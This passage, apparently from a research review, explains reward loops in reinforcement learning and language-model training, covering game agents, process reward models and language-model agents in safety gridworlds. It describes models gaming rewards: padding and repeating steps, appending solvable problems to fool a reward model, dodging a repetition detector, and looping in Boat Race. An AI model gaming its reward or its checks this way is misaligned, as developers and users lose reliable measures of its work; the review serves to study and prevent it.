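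After about 1.4 million episodes, the best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, collected diamonds in almost 20%, and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal managed 57%, 15% and 12%. The quotas only partly explain these results, because an agent that started with random behaviour and had the same rewards never learned to collect logs reliably.

Rewarding each item only when the agent obtains it also caused a problem. The quickest way to collect stone is to dig straight down after making a wooden pickaxe, leaving the crafting table on the surface. The agent needs the table to make its next tool, but it had already received the full reward for making the table.

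### Visit counts and penalties for going back

Methods that reward exploration need to prevent loops, because an agent could otherwise keep earning reward by moving back and forth between two interesting places. RIDE (2020) rewards an agent for changing its surroundings and divides the reward by the square root of the number of times it has visited the new state in the current episode. The fourth visit earns half as much as the first, and the hundredth earns a tenth. The total can still grow without limit, so RIDE relies on other behavior earning more reward. NovelD (2021) rewards moving from a familiar state to a less familiar one, and only on the first visit in an episode.

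*Cyclophobic Reinforcement Learning* (Wagner, Arndt and colleagues, 2023) penalizes repetition instead of rewarding novelty. The agent loses 1 each time it repeats a state-action pair within an episode, and the total penalty has no limit. In the race, a second circuit would repeat ten such pairs, so the agent would lose 10 and gain only 1.

Counting state-action pairs instead of states lets an agent turn back with less penalty, since leaving a dead end takes different actions from entering it. Wagner and colleagues also apply the penalty to smaller, cropped views around the agent. Walking into any wall leaves the view unchanged, so an agent that has learned to avoid this in one corridor need not relearn it in the next. They report better sample efficiency than other leading methods on a range of grid tasks with rare rewards.

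Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026), in *PokeRL*, used milder penalties against the Pokémon Red agent that paced between two tiles. They trained agents on three early parts of the game: leaving a house, finding tall grass and winning a battle. Moving earned a reward of 0.2 per unit of distance.

Three added checks penalize repetition. The agent loses a little reward after visiting a tile more than three times in an episode, and more after five visits. It also loses reward if its last 20 actions contain a repeating pattern, or if it keeps returning to within a small distance of an earlier position. The final penalties ranged from 0.02 to 0.2, so one at the top of the range cancels the reward for a one-tile step. Much larger penalties had made training collapse.

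An episode counted as a "loop episode" if the agent visited one tile more than 10 times or triggered the pattern check more than 20 times. In samples of 1,000 episodes, the share of loop episodes fell from 41.2% without the checks to 4.7% with them. Because this measure counts much the same behaviour as the penalties do, the drop shows that the agents learned to avoid the penalties, but not whether they played better. With the full system, the agents left the house in about 65% of episodes, reached the grass in about 60% and won about half of their battles, but these figures do not show how much the penalties contributed.

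Mudireddy and Patibandla have better evidence on memory. They gave an agent an extra image marking every tile it had visited on the current map, and compared it over 300,000 steps with an agent that lacked the image. The agent with the image covered 41% of the tiles in the starting town, compared with 12% for the other agent, and averaged 3.1 steps per distinct tile instead of 4.8. The image records only whether a tile has been visited, so the agent still can't distinguish a third visit, which carries no penalty, from a fourth.

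### What counts as a repeat

A once-only reward works only as well as its test for whether something is new. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of researchers' own accounts of surprising results, describes an earlier Pokémon Red agent, trained by Peter Whidden, that received a reward for each new screen. The program compared the current screen with a store of earlier ones. If none was similar enough, it gave the reward and stored the current screen.

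The agent left the first building quickly and then stayed in one part of the starting town. Animated water, flowers and people walking about kept producing screens that the program had not stored. The program rewarded each new screen, as intended, but random changes kept supplying new ones, as with the television in the maze, so the agent could collect rewards without going anywhere. Whidden solved the problem by requiring a larger difference between screens.

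A test that is too strict has the opposite fault. If it treats two similar rooms as the same place, the agent gets no reward for finding the second one.

Designers can sometimes base a quota on the task. Dharna and colleagues report that agents in StarCraft II, a war game, earned reward for damaging enemy units, including their shields. One side's shields grow back, so the agents left these units alive, waited for the shields to recover and attacked again. The designer could reward damage to each unit only up to the total of its starting health and shields, which is enough to destroy a unit that does not recover.

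### Side effects

Limits on repetition also affect repetition that the task requires. In PokeRL, the agent loses reward for pressing the same button more than three times in a row. Mudireddy and Patibandla report that a person sometimes has to step in during the game's text dialogues. They do not attribute this to the penalty, but it may be partly responsible, because players get through dialogue by pressing one button repeatedly.

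It can be hard to choose a limit, as in the dungeon exploration game NetHack. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters instead of going deeper. A small quota on kills would remove the reward for this, but a player also has to fight to survive and grow stronger. A reward machine can sometimes help by renewing a reward only after the agent has done something else. For example, a guard robot could earn a reward of 1 each time it has visited four places in order. This is still a reward loop, but the robot has to complete the whole patrol to earn each reward.

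Decay also weakens the learning signal. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 1 for the first tile it cleans and 10% less for each tile after that. The fiftieth tile earns less than 0.006. A robot that learns to clean the last few tiles earns almost no extra reward, and small variations in how quickly it cleans the first few can hide the improvement. Shrinking rewards are therefore safer for incidental actions than for the main goal. VPT made this distinction between planks and diamonds.

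Limiting one reward can send the agent to another. At γ = 0.9999, a quota of three on the 10-step circuit helps little if the course also has a 12-step circuit without a quota. The agent collects its three rewards, moves to the other circuit and never finishes. A single cap on the total from all such rewards would prevent this without the designer having to find every loop, but once the agent reached the cap, useful steps would go unrewarded too.

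Counters that reset with each episode create a further problem if the agent can benefit from starting again. This can happen when the task restarts and the agent maximises its average reward per step, but not when it maximises its return within one episode, because later rewards don't count. Suppose the first 10 steps of a 50-step course hold five once-only rewards of 1, and the finish is worth 15. Driving the whole course earns 20 in 50 steps, or 0.4 per step. Crashing after the fifth reward and restarting at once earns 5 in 10 steps, or 0.5 per step. The agent therefore earns more per step by repeatedly collecting the five rewards and crashing. The Road Runner agent did something similar within a single episode when it lost lives to replay Level 1.

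The designer could keep the counts from one episode to the next, so that restarting doesn't restore any rewards. But then an agent that collected a reward in its first episode gets nothing for doing the same thing in its hundredth, and it may stop doing something it still needs to do. Alternatively, the designer can keep resetting the counts and penalize crashing by at least as much as the rewards it restores. In this example, a penalty of 5 for crashing cancels the gain from each short run.

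## Reward loops in language-model training

A language model can get into a reward loop if its reward depends on only a small part of the text so far. For example, a program that scores each sentence for correctness may give a true statement the same score the tenth time as the first, so the model can gain more reward by repeating it. The model never strictly returns to an earlier state, because its state is the text so far and every token makes that text longer, but the part of the state that affects the reward repeats.

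Such scores usually come from process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. Developers use them because checking only the final answer gives the model one number for a response that may be thousands of tokens long. That check, known as a verifiable reward, typically gives 1 if the answer matches a known one and 0 otherwise. It gives no step scores for the model to exploit, but it works only for problems with known answers.

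### Sums, means and minimums

Suppose a process reward model gives 0.9 to every sound step and 0.2 to a wrong one. A language model solves a problem in five steps and can add harmless restatements such as "so x is 4, as found above". The table shows the language model's reward when the trainer uses the sum, the mean or the minimum of the scores.

| Response | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
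| Five sound steps | 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Five sound steps and ten restatements | 13.5 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Four sound steps and one wrong step | 3.8 | 0.76 | 0.2 |
| Four sound steps, one wrong step and ten restatements | 12.8 | 0.85 | 0.2 |
| One harmless sentence and no solution | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

When the rewards are summed, the restatements triple the reward, and a padded wrong solution earns far more than a short correct one. An extra reward of 1 for the right answer doesn't help much, because two restatements earn more than that. A larger reward doesn't stop the padding, since the model can pad first and answer afterwards. Without discounting, only the cap on response length limits the reward it can collect.

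Averaging the step scores removes the reward for padding a flawless solution, but restating correct steps still dilutes the effect of an error. Taking the minimum score prevents this dilution too. However, under both rules a single harmless sentence earns as much as a perfect solution. Under the minimum, further steps can lower the reward but never raise it, so the model has an incentive to write as little as possible.

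A trainer can also keep the sum and change the scores. One way is to subtract a threshold from each score and set any positive result to zero. With a threshold of 0.8, sound steps and restatements earn nothing and the wrong step loses 0.6. Saying nothing also earns 0, so the right answer needs its own reward. Rewarding the change in a score from one step to the next, as ViStep-RL does with progress, also stops padding, because the intermediate scores cancel in the sum.

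### Padding and repetition in training

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, without checking its final answers. They tried a standard process reward model and another, called PQM, that learns to rank neighbouring steps. With each, the reward climbed quickly while accuracy fell. Responses became excessively long, and repetition, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, came close to 1. This would be expected if the model earned a good score each time it repeated itself.

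Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found that a mean can also produce padding. Their best process reward model explains its judgement of each step before marking it correct or incorrect, then gives a verdict on the whole solution. One of the rewards they built from it was

0.4 × (share of steps marked correct) + 0.6 × (verdict, 0 or 1)

During training, the reward and the number of steps rose steadily. The model solved one problem in 19 steps early on but later took 39, splitting simple additions into several intermediate calculations. This reward led to the lowest accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared.

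Even a small gain from this padding can matter in training. If the reward model accepts the answer but marks two steps as wrong in each version, the reward is 0.958 for 19 steps and 0.979 for 39. Rahman and colleagues trained with GRPO, which subtracts the average reward of a group of solutions to the same problem and divides by the standard deviation. If a group contained only these two solutions, their scores would become −1 and +1, just as if one had been right and the other wrong. Their groups had 16 solutions, but small differences can be magnified in the same way whenever all 16 answers get the same verdict, because the solutions' rewards then differ only by the share of steps marked correct.

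Another of their rewards produced even more steps. It applies the verdict on a whole solution only to steps whose own marks agree with that verdict, so that training does not discourage the correct steps of a failed solution. Without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions kept growing. The reward model was unreliable on long solutions and marked few of their steps as wrong, so almost every step of an accepted solution counted in the language model's favour. This reward gave the highest accuracy of the four methods, averaging 44.0% over three benchmarks, presumably with the penalty in place.

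When the reward used only the final verdict and ignored the individual marks, the model averaged 41.1% on the same benchmarks, compared with 38% when the reward came from a check against known answers. The verdict-only reward doesn't directly favor extra steps, but it needed rules about format. Without them, the model attempted the given problem and then appended an unrelated one that it could solve. The reward model judged the appended problem, so the training reward reached its maximum while accuracy fell to almost zero. One appended problem was enough, so the model padded its answers without looping.

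### Repeated critiques

Repetition can also arise in models that judge other models. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to critique two responses and say which was better. A model can guess correctly half the time, so they also rewarded critiques that resembled those of human reviewers.

The training reward first measured resemblance by recall, the share of the human's points that also appear in the model's critiques. If a human makes four points, a model that makes forty may well cover all of them, and the other thirty-six don't lower its recall. The model learned to write an excessive number of critiques. Its training reward rose, but its performance on benchmarks got worse.

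Wang and colleagues then switched to the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's points that match the human's. A critique that makes forty points, four of which match, now scores only 0.18. But after longer training, the model began to repeat identical critiques. Its responses became excessively long, the reward for critiques rose unreasonably, and the reward for choosing the better response declined.

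They do not explain how the repetition increased the reward, but the formula suggests one way. A critique earned its bonus if its F1 score was above 0.5. Suppose the human makes two points, and the model makes one that matches and three that don't. Its precision is 1/4, its recall is 1/2 and its F1 score is 0.33. If the model repeats the matching point five more times and each copy counts as a match, precision rises to 6/9 and the F1 score to 0.57, which earns the bonus.

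The bonus was a fixed amount that the model could collect only once per response. This ceiling on the reward did not prevent repetition, because repetition helped the model reach it. Wang and colleagues revised the instructions to the program that measures similarity so that it checks for repeated arguments first. They give no figures for the repetition or for the effect of the check.

### Scoring the worst step

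In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared summing the step rewards with taking their minimum. They trained a process reward model on human judgements of individual reasoning steps and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 mathematics problems. With the sum, training collapsed at training step 25, even when they also checked the final answers to a tenth of the problems. By training step 80, the model averaged around 30% on five benchmarks, compared with 39.5% before training.

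Cheng and colleagues describe this failure as thinking without solving. In their example, a response begins with three steps that plan the solution, followed by six that carry it out, some of them wrongly. Training on summed rewards makes the high-scoring planning steps more likely and the low-scoring wrong steps less likely, so the model learns to plan without calculating.

Their alternative gives the worst step's score to that step and every step before it, and gives later steps zero. In the same example, this makes every step less likely, and the first wrong step's probability falls the most. The method uses the lowest score, whereas the one Veviurko and colleagues used in their maze uses the highest reward. Repeating a good step adds nothing under either method.

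To get this result from ordinary training code, they multiply each score by a weight before adding the scores up. For scores r₁ to rₙ, the weight on rᵢ is

exp(−rᵢ/T) / [exp(−r₁/T) + … + exp(−rₙ/T)]

Lower scores get larger weights, and a small T gives almost all the weight to the lowest score. At T = 0.1, the value they used, the response in the table with four sound steps and one wrong step gets a total of 0.203, close to its minimum of 0.2. Adding ten restatements raises this only to 0.209. Padding still increases the total slightly, but the model would need about 1,100 sound steps to bring it halfway from 0.2 to 0.9.

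With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. But when the process reward was the only reward, the model started to exploit it at step 270, giving irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday.", or nothing. The reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the score cannot reflect whether a polite remark is the entire answer. Cheng and colleagues saw this exploitation in every experiment that relied on process rewards alone.

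This case, in the last row of the table, resembles that of the robots that fell over to avoid further penalties. With the reward for extra steps removed, writing a solution could only lower the model's reward.

Checking the final answers to 800 of the 8,000 problems kept training stable. The model trained with this mixed reward averaged 53.3% on the five benchmarks, against 49.3% with process rewards alone and 48.3% with answer checks on every problem. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they leave out the later collapse. Most of the lead comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the mixed reward scored 82.5% and the other two scored 60%. On the other four, the three averages are within 0.7 points. The mixed reward also came first on two other base models, by 2 to 3 points, so it probably has some advantage, though a smaller one than the gap in the five-benchmark averages.

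### Repetition that passes the answer check

Answer checks do not always prevent repetition. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues kept the answer checks but doubled the process rewards, and trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of the same size. For 360 steps, wrong responses were longer and more repetitive than correct ones, but this did no harm because training discouraged wrong responses. The first long, highly repetitive responses with correct answers appeared at step 361. The checker gave them full reward, the model quickly learned to repeat itself, and training had collapsed by step 365.

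Cheng and colleagues tried giving these responses a reward of 0 instead of 1. They detected repetition by comparing parts of a response and measuring the length of the matching passages. This did not help much because the model learned to repeat content in ways the test did not detect. The failure resembles the one in Pokémon Red, where the reward depended on a test for new screens, but here the test had to detect old material in a new form.

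They suggest that process reward models should learn to score the quality of a whole pattern of steps as well as the correctness of each step. Every sentence in a repetitive solution may be true, so a model trained only to find errors may not penalize it.

### Comparing solutions of different lengths

Comparing responses to the same problem can reward a model for using more or fewer steps, even when the total reward does not depend on the number of steps.

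In one version of their method, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step score of the other responses from the score of each step. Suppose two responses each have a total score of 0.9, one over three steps and the other over nine. The longer response averages 0.1 per step, so the shorter one gets 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6. The shorter one averages 0.3 per step, so the longer one gets 0.9 − 9 × 0.3 = −1.8. Training therefore strongly favours the shorter response, even though the two were equally good.

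The model learned to write its whole solution as a single step with a very large number of tokens. That defeats the purpose of a process reward model, which then has only one step to score. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by averaging over tokens, up to the maximum response length, instead of over steps.

Rahman and colleagues found the same collapse with a method from earlier work. It gives each correct step 1/K and each incorrect step −1/K, where K is the number of steps, so a flawless solution of any length totals 1. The method then subtracts the average score over all steps of all solutions from each step's score and divides by the standard deviation. For example, if one flawless solution has one step and another has four, the step scores are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, with an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The single step then gets +2, while each of the four steps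 gets −0.5, for a total of −2.

The model responded by putting everything inside one pair of step markers. A trainer could count steps by content instead, but would then need a reliable way to tell where each step ends.

### A reward that extra steps cannot raise

Zhang and colleagues designed a reward that cannot increase with length. Their model estimates h, the probability that a step is the first to go wrong, given that every earlier step was right. The reward for the step is

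log(1 − h)

The reward for each step is ln(1 − h), where h is the estimated probability that the step is wrong. The reward is 0 if the step is certainly sound and negative otherwise. The sum of the rewards over a solution is the logarithm of the estimated probability that every step is sound. If every step has h = 0.1, five steps total −0.53, which corresponds to a probability of 0.59. Ten more such steps lower the total to −1.58 and the probability to 0.21. Adding a restatement that is certainly sound leaves the total unchanged.

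The method is derived from potential-based shaping, with the logarithm of that probability as the potential. As in ViStep-RL, the potential does not drop to 0 at the end, so the theorem about preserving optimal policies gives no guarantee here, and the method depends on how well the model estimates h.

Because no reward is above 0, a model could in principle avoid every negative reward by writing nothing, as happened with the minimum. In the experiments, accuracy held up, and the model did not fall into the repetition seen with the two ordinary process rewards. Without any answer checks, it reached 77.8% on MATH500, a 500-problem set, compared with 71.6% and 72.0% for those two and 76.0% for the minimum.

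The gaps on smaller benchmarks are harder to interpret. On AIME 2024, the new reward scored 43.3% and the minimum scored 26.6%, a difference of five problems out of 30. Adding answer checks to the new reward lowered its AIME score to 33.3%, although it improved the result on the other five benchmarks. That drop may well be due to chance, and so may part of the new reward's lead over the minimum.

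### Rewards for calling tools

An agent that can search the web or run programs could farm rewards from tool calls in the same way as from reasoning steps. Suppose a designer encourages research by giving a reward of 0.1 for each valid search and 1 for a correct answer. The agent can repeat one search eleven times to earn 1.1, more than the reward for the answer, and still answer afterwards to collect both rewards.

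Rewarding searches only when the answer is right doesn't remove the loop. If a correct answer earns 1 and each search adds 0.1, the agent earns 3 for answering correctly after 20 searches but only 1.1 after one search. Rewarding at most three searches would limit the total search reward to 0.3, which is less than the agent loses by answering wrongly.

### Language models in Boat Race

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on text versions of the gridworlds that Leike and colleagues built in 2017. In one of these, Boat Race, an agent can earn as much by stepping on and off one arrow tile as by sailing round the track. The model receives the board as rows of characters and writes down its reasoning before each move. The prompt identifies the agent's symbol, lists the four possible moves and shows the last few boards and moves. It leaves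 out the goal and the reward rules, partly because a model might recognise the task from its training data and imitate the safe behaviour.

They ran four models without any training on the task. Each model played a total of 100 episodes across five random seeds, and each episode lasted 50 steps instead of the original 100.

| Model | Average reward | Average intended performance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 |
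| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |

In one episode, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two cells from about step 36. It noted in its written reasoning that it had been oscillating, but it carried on. Qwen3-235B-Thinking sailed laps instead. Under the original task's scoring, an agent can earn at most about 25 in 50 steps, and its intended performance cannot exceed 50, so Qwen3-235B-Thinking was close to the maximum on both.

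Çağatan and Zhao call GPT-5-mini's behaviour reward hacking, but the evidence is weak. The prompt contained no information about rewards, so the model had no indication that the loop earned any. It also earned far less than the 25 that a perfect loop would have earned, and less than the model that sailed laps. Its behaviour looks more like getting stuck without a strategy.

Çağatan and Zhao tested the effect of stating the goal only with Qwen3-235B-Instruct. When the prompt asked it to complete laps, its intended performance rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still less than half of what the Thinking version achieved without being told. Letting the Instruct version write longer responses did not improve its performance. More reasoning effort raised GPT-5-mini's intended performance from 12.7 to 21.2. Çağatan and Zhao treat these scores as comparable, but the gain is sizeable. All four models date from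 2025 and two are small versions, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models.

### Training on the Boat Race reward

The training experiments give better evidence of a reward loop. Çağatan and Zhao trained four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, with GRPO on the reward itself. Before training, all four had strongly negative scores for both reward and intended performance. After training, all four followed the back-and-forth loop. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned it almost perfectly and made hardly any progress round the track, ending with a reward of about 22 and an intended performance near 0.

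Because of its cost, the 14-billion-parameter run stopped after more than 100 training steps, before it had fully settled. The model's behaviour might have changed with more training, but nothing in the reward would have encouraged laps. The older algorithms A2C and Rainbow had learned the same loop in 2017, starting from random moves.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the result to poor exploration. A language model can already read the board and head for the nearest reward, so it finds the loop at once and never tries a lap. They also point out that GRPO scores a whole episode by its total reward, so an agent that completes most of a lap gets much the same signal as one that loops from the start. Both explanations are plausible but incomplete. The laps would have earned no more than the loop, so training would not have favored laps even if the model had tried both.

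### Entering the water

In Island Navigation, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into the water around it. Each step reduces the reward by 1, and the episode ends when the agent enters the goal or the water. All four untrained models in the first experiment came close to the maximum of about 45, and GPT-5-mini averaged 46.0.

The smaller Qwen2.5 models learned to walk into the water. Çağatan and Zhao looked at individual episodes and found that the models treated water as the goal, probably because both end the episode. Entering the water after a few steps also incurs a smaller penalty than wandering until time runs out, so GRPO rated those episodes as relatively good and reinforced the mistake.

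Suppose the water is three steps away, a successful attempt returns 46, and in a failed attempt the model wanders for all 50 steps and gets −50. Walking into the water returns −3, so trying to reach the goal has a higher average return only if the model succeeds in at least about 49% of its attempts. Almost any model that starts below this rate will first learn to end the episode, even though reaching the goal is by far the best policy.

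The tendency to enter the water may have existed before training. The untrained 14-billion-parameter model averaged −2.1 with no variation between seeds, which fits episodes that ended in the water after about two steps. Training helped this model in one run, which scored nearly 45 by going to the goal, but the other runs did not reach the goal reliably. The 7-billion-parameter model kept entering the water.

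### The remedies tried

Çağatan and Zhao tried several changes to the training, though not all of them in Boat Race. The table covers four test worlds, two of which have not been described yet. In Absent Supervisor, the agent is punished for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, but it should avoid the shortcut either way. In Distributional Shift, the agent has to avoid lava that may have moved since training.

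| Change | Where they tried it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models, up to 14 billion parameters | All four worlds | The Boat Race loop remained, and one run escaped the water |
| Credit for individual moves | Absent Supervisor, Island Navigation | The same failures |
| A prompt that encourages exploration | Absent Supervisor | The model took the shortcut later |
| A history of 10 moves instead of 2 | Absent Supervisor | The same shortcut |
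| A small bonus for varied output | All four worlds | The same failures, with Distributional Shift already going well |

Çağatan and Zhao assigned credit to individual moves using GiGPO, which compares different moves made from the same state. This gives useful information only if some episodes contain the better move. The bonus for varied output rewards a model for spreading its choices over more tokens. When they made it ten times as large, the model wrote incoherent text. They suggest that an agent needs to commit to a different route for many steps, rather than just choose its words more randomly.

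Only the change of size and the bonus for varied output therefore tested the Boat Race loop, and neither changes which behaviour earns more reward. A longer history might have helped the models notice they were going back and forth, but GPT-5-mini did notice and kept doing it.

The models might not have learned to sail laps even with a bonus for each one, because in Island Navigation most of them never learned to reach a goal that was worth far more than the water.
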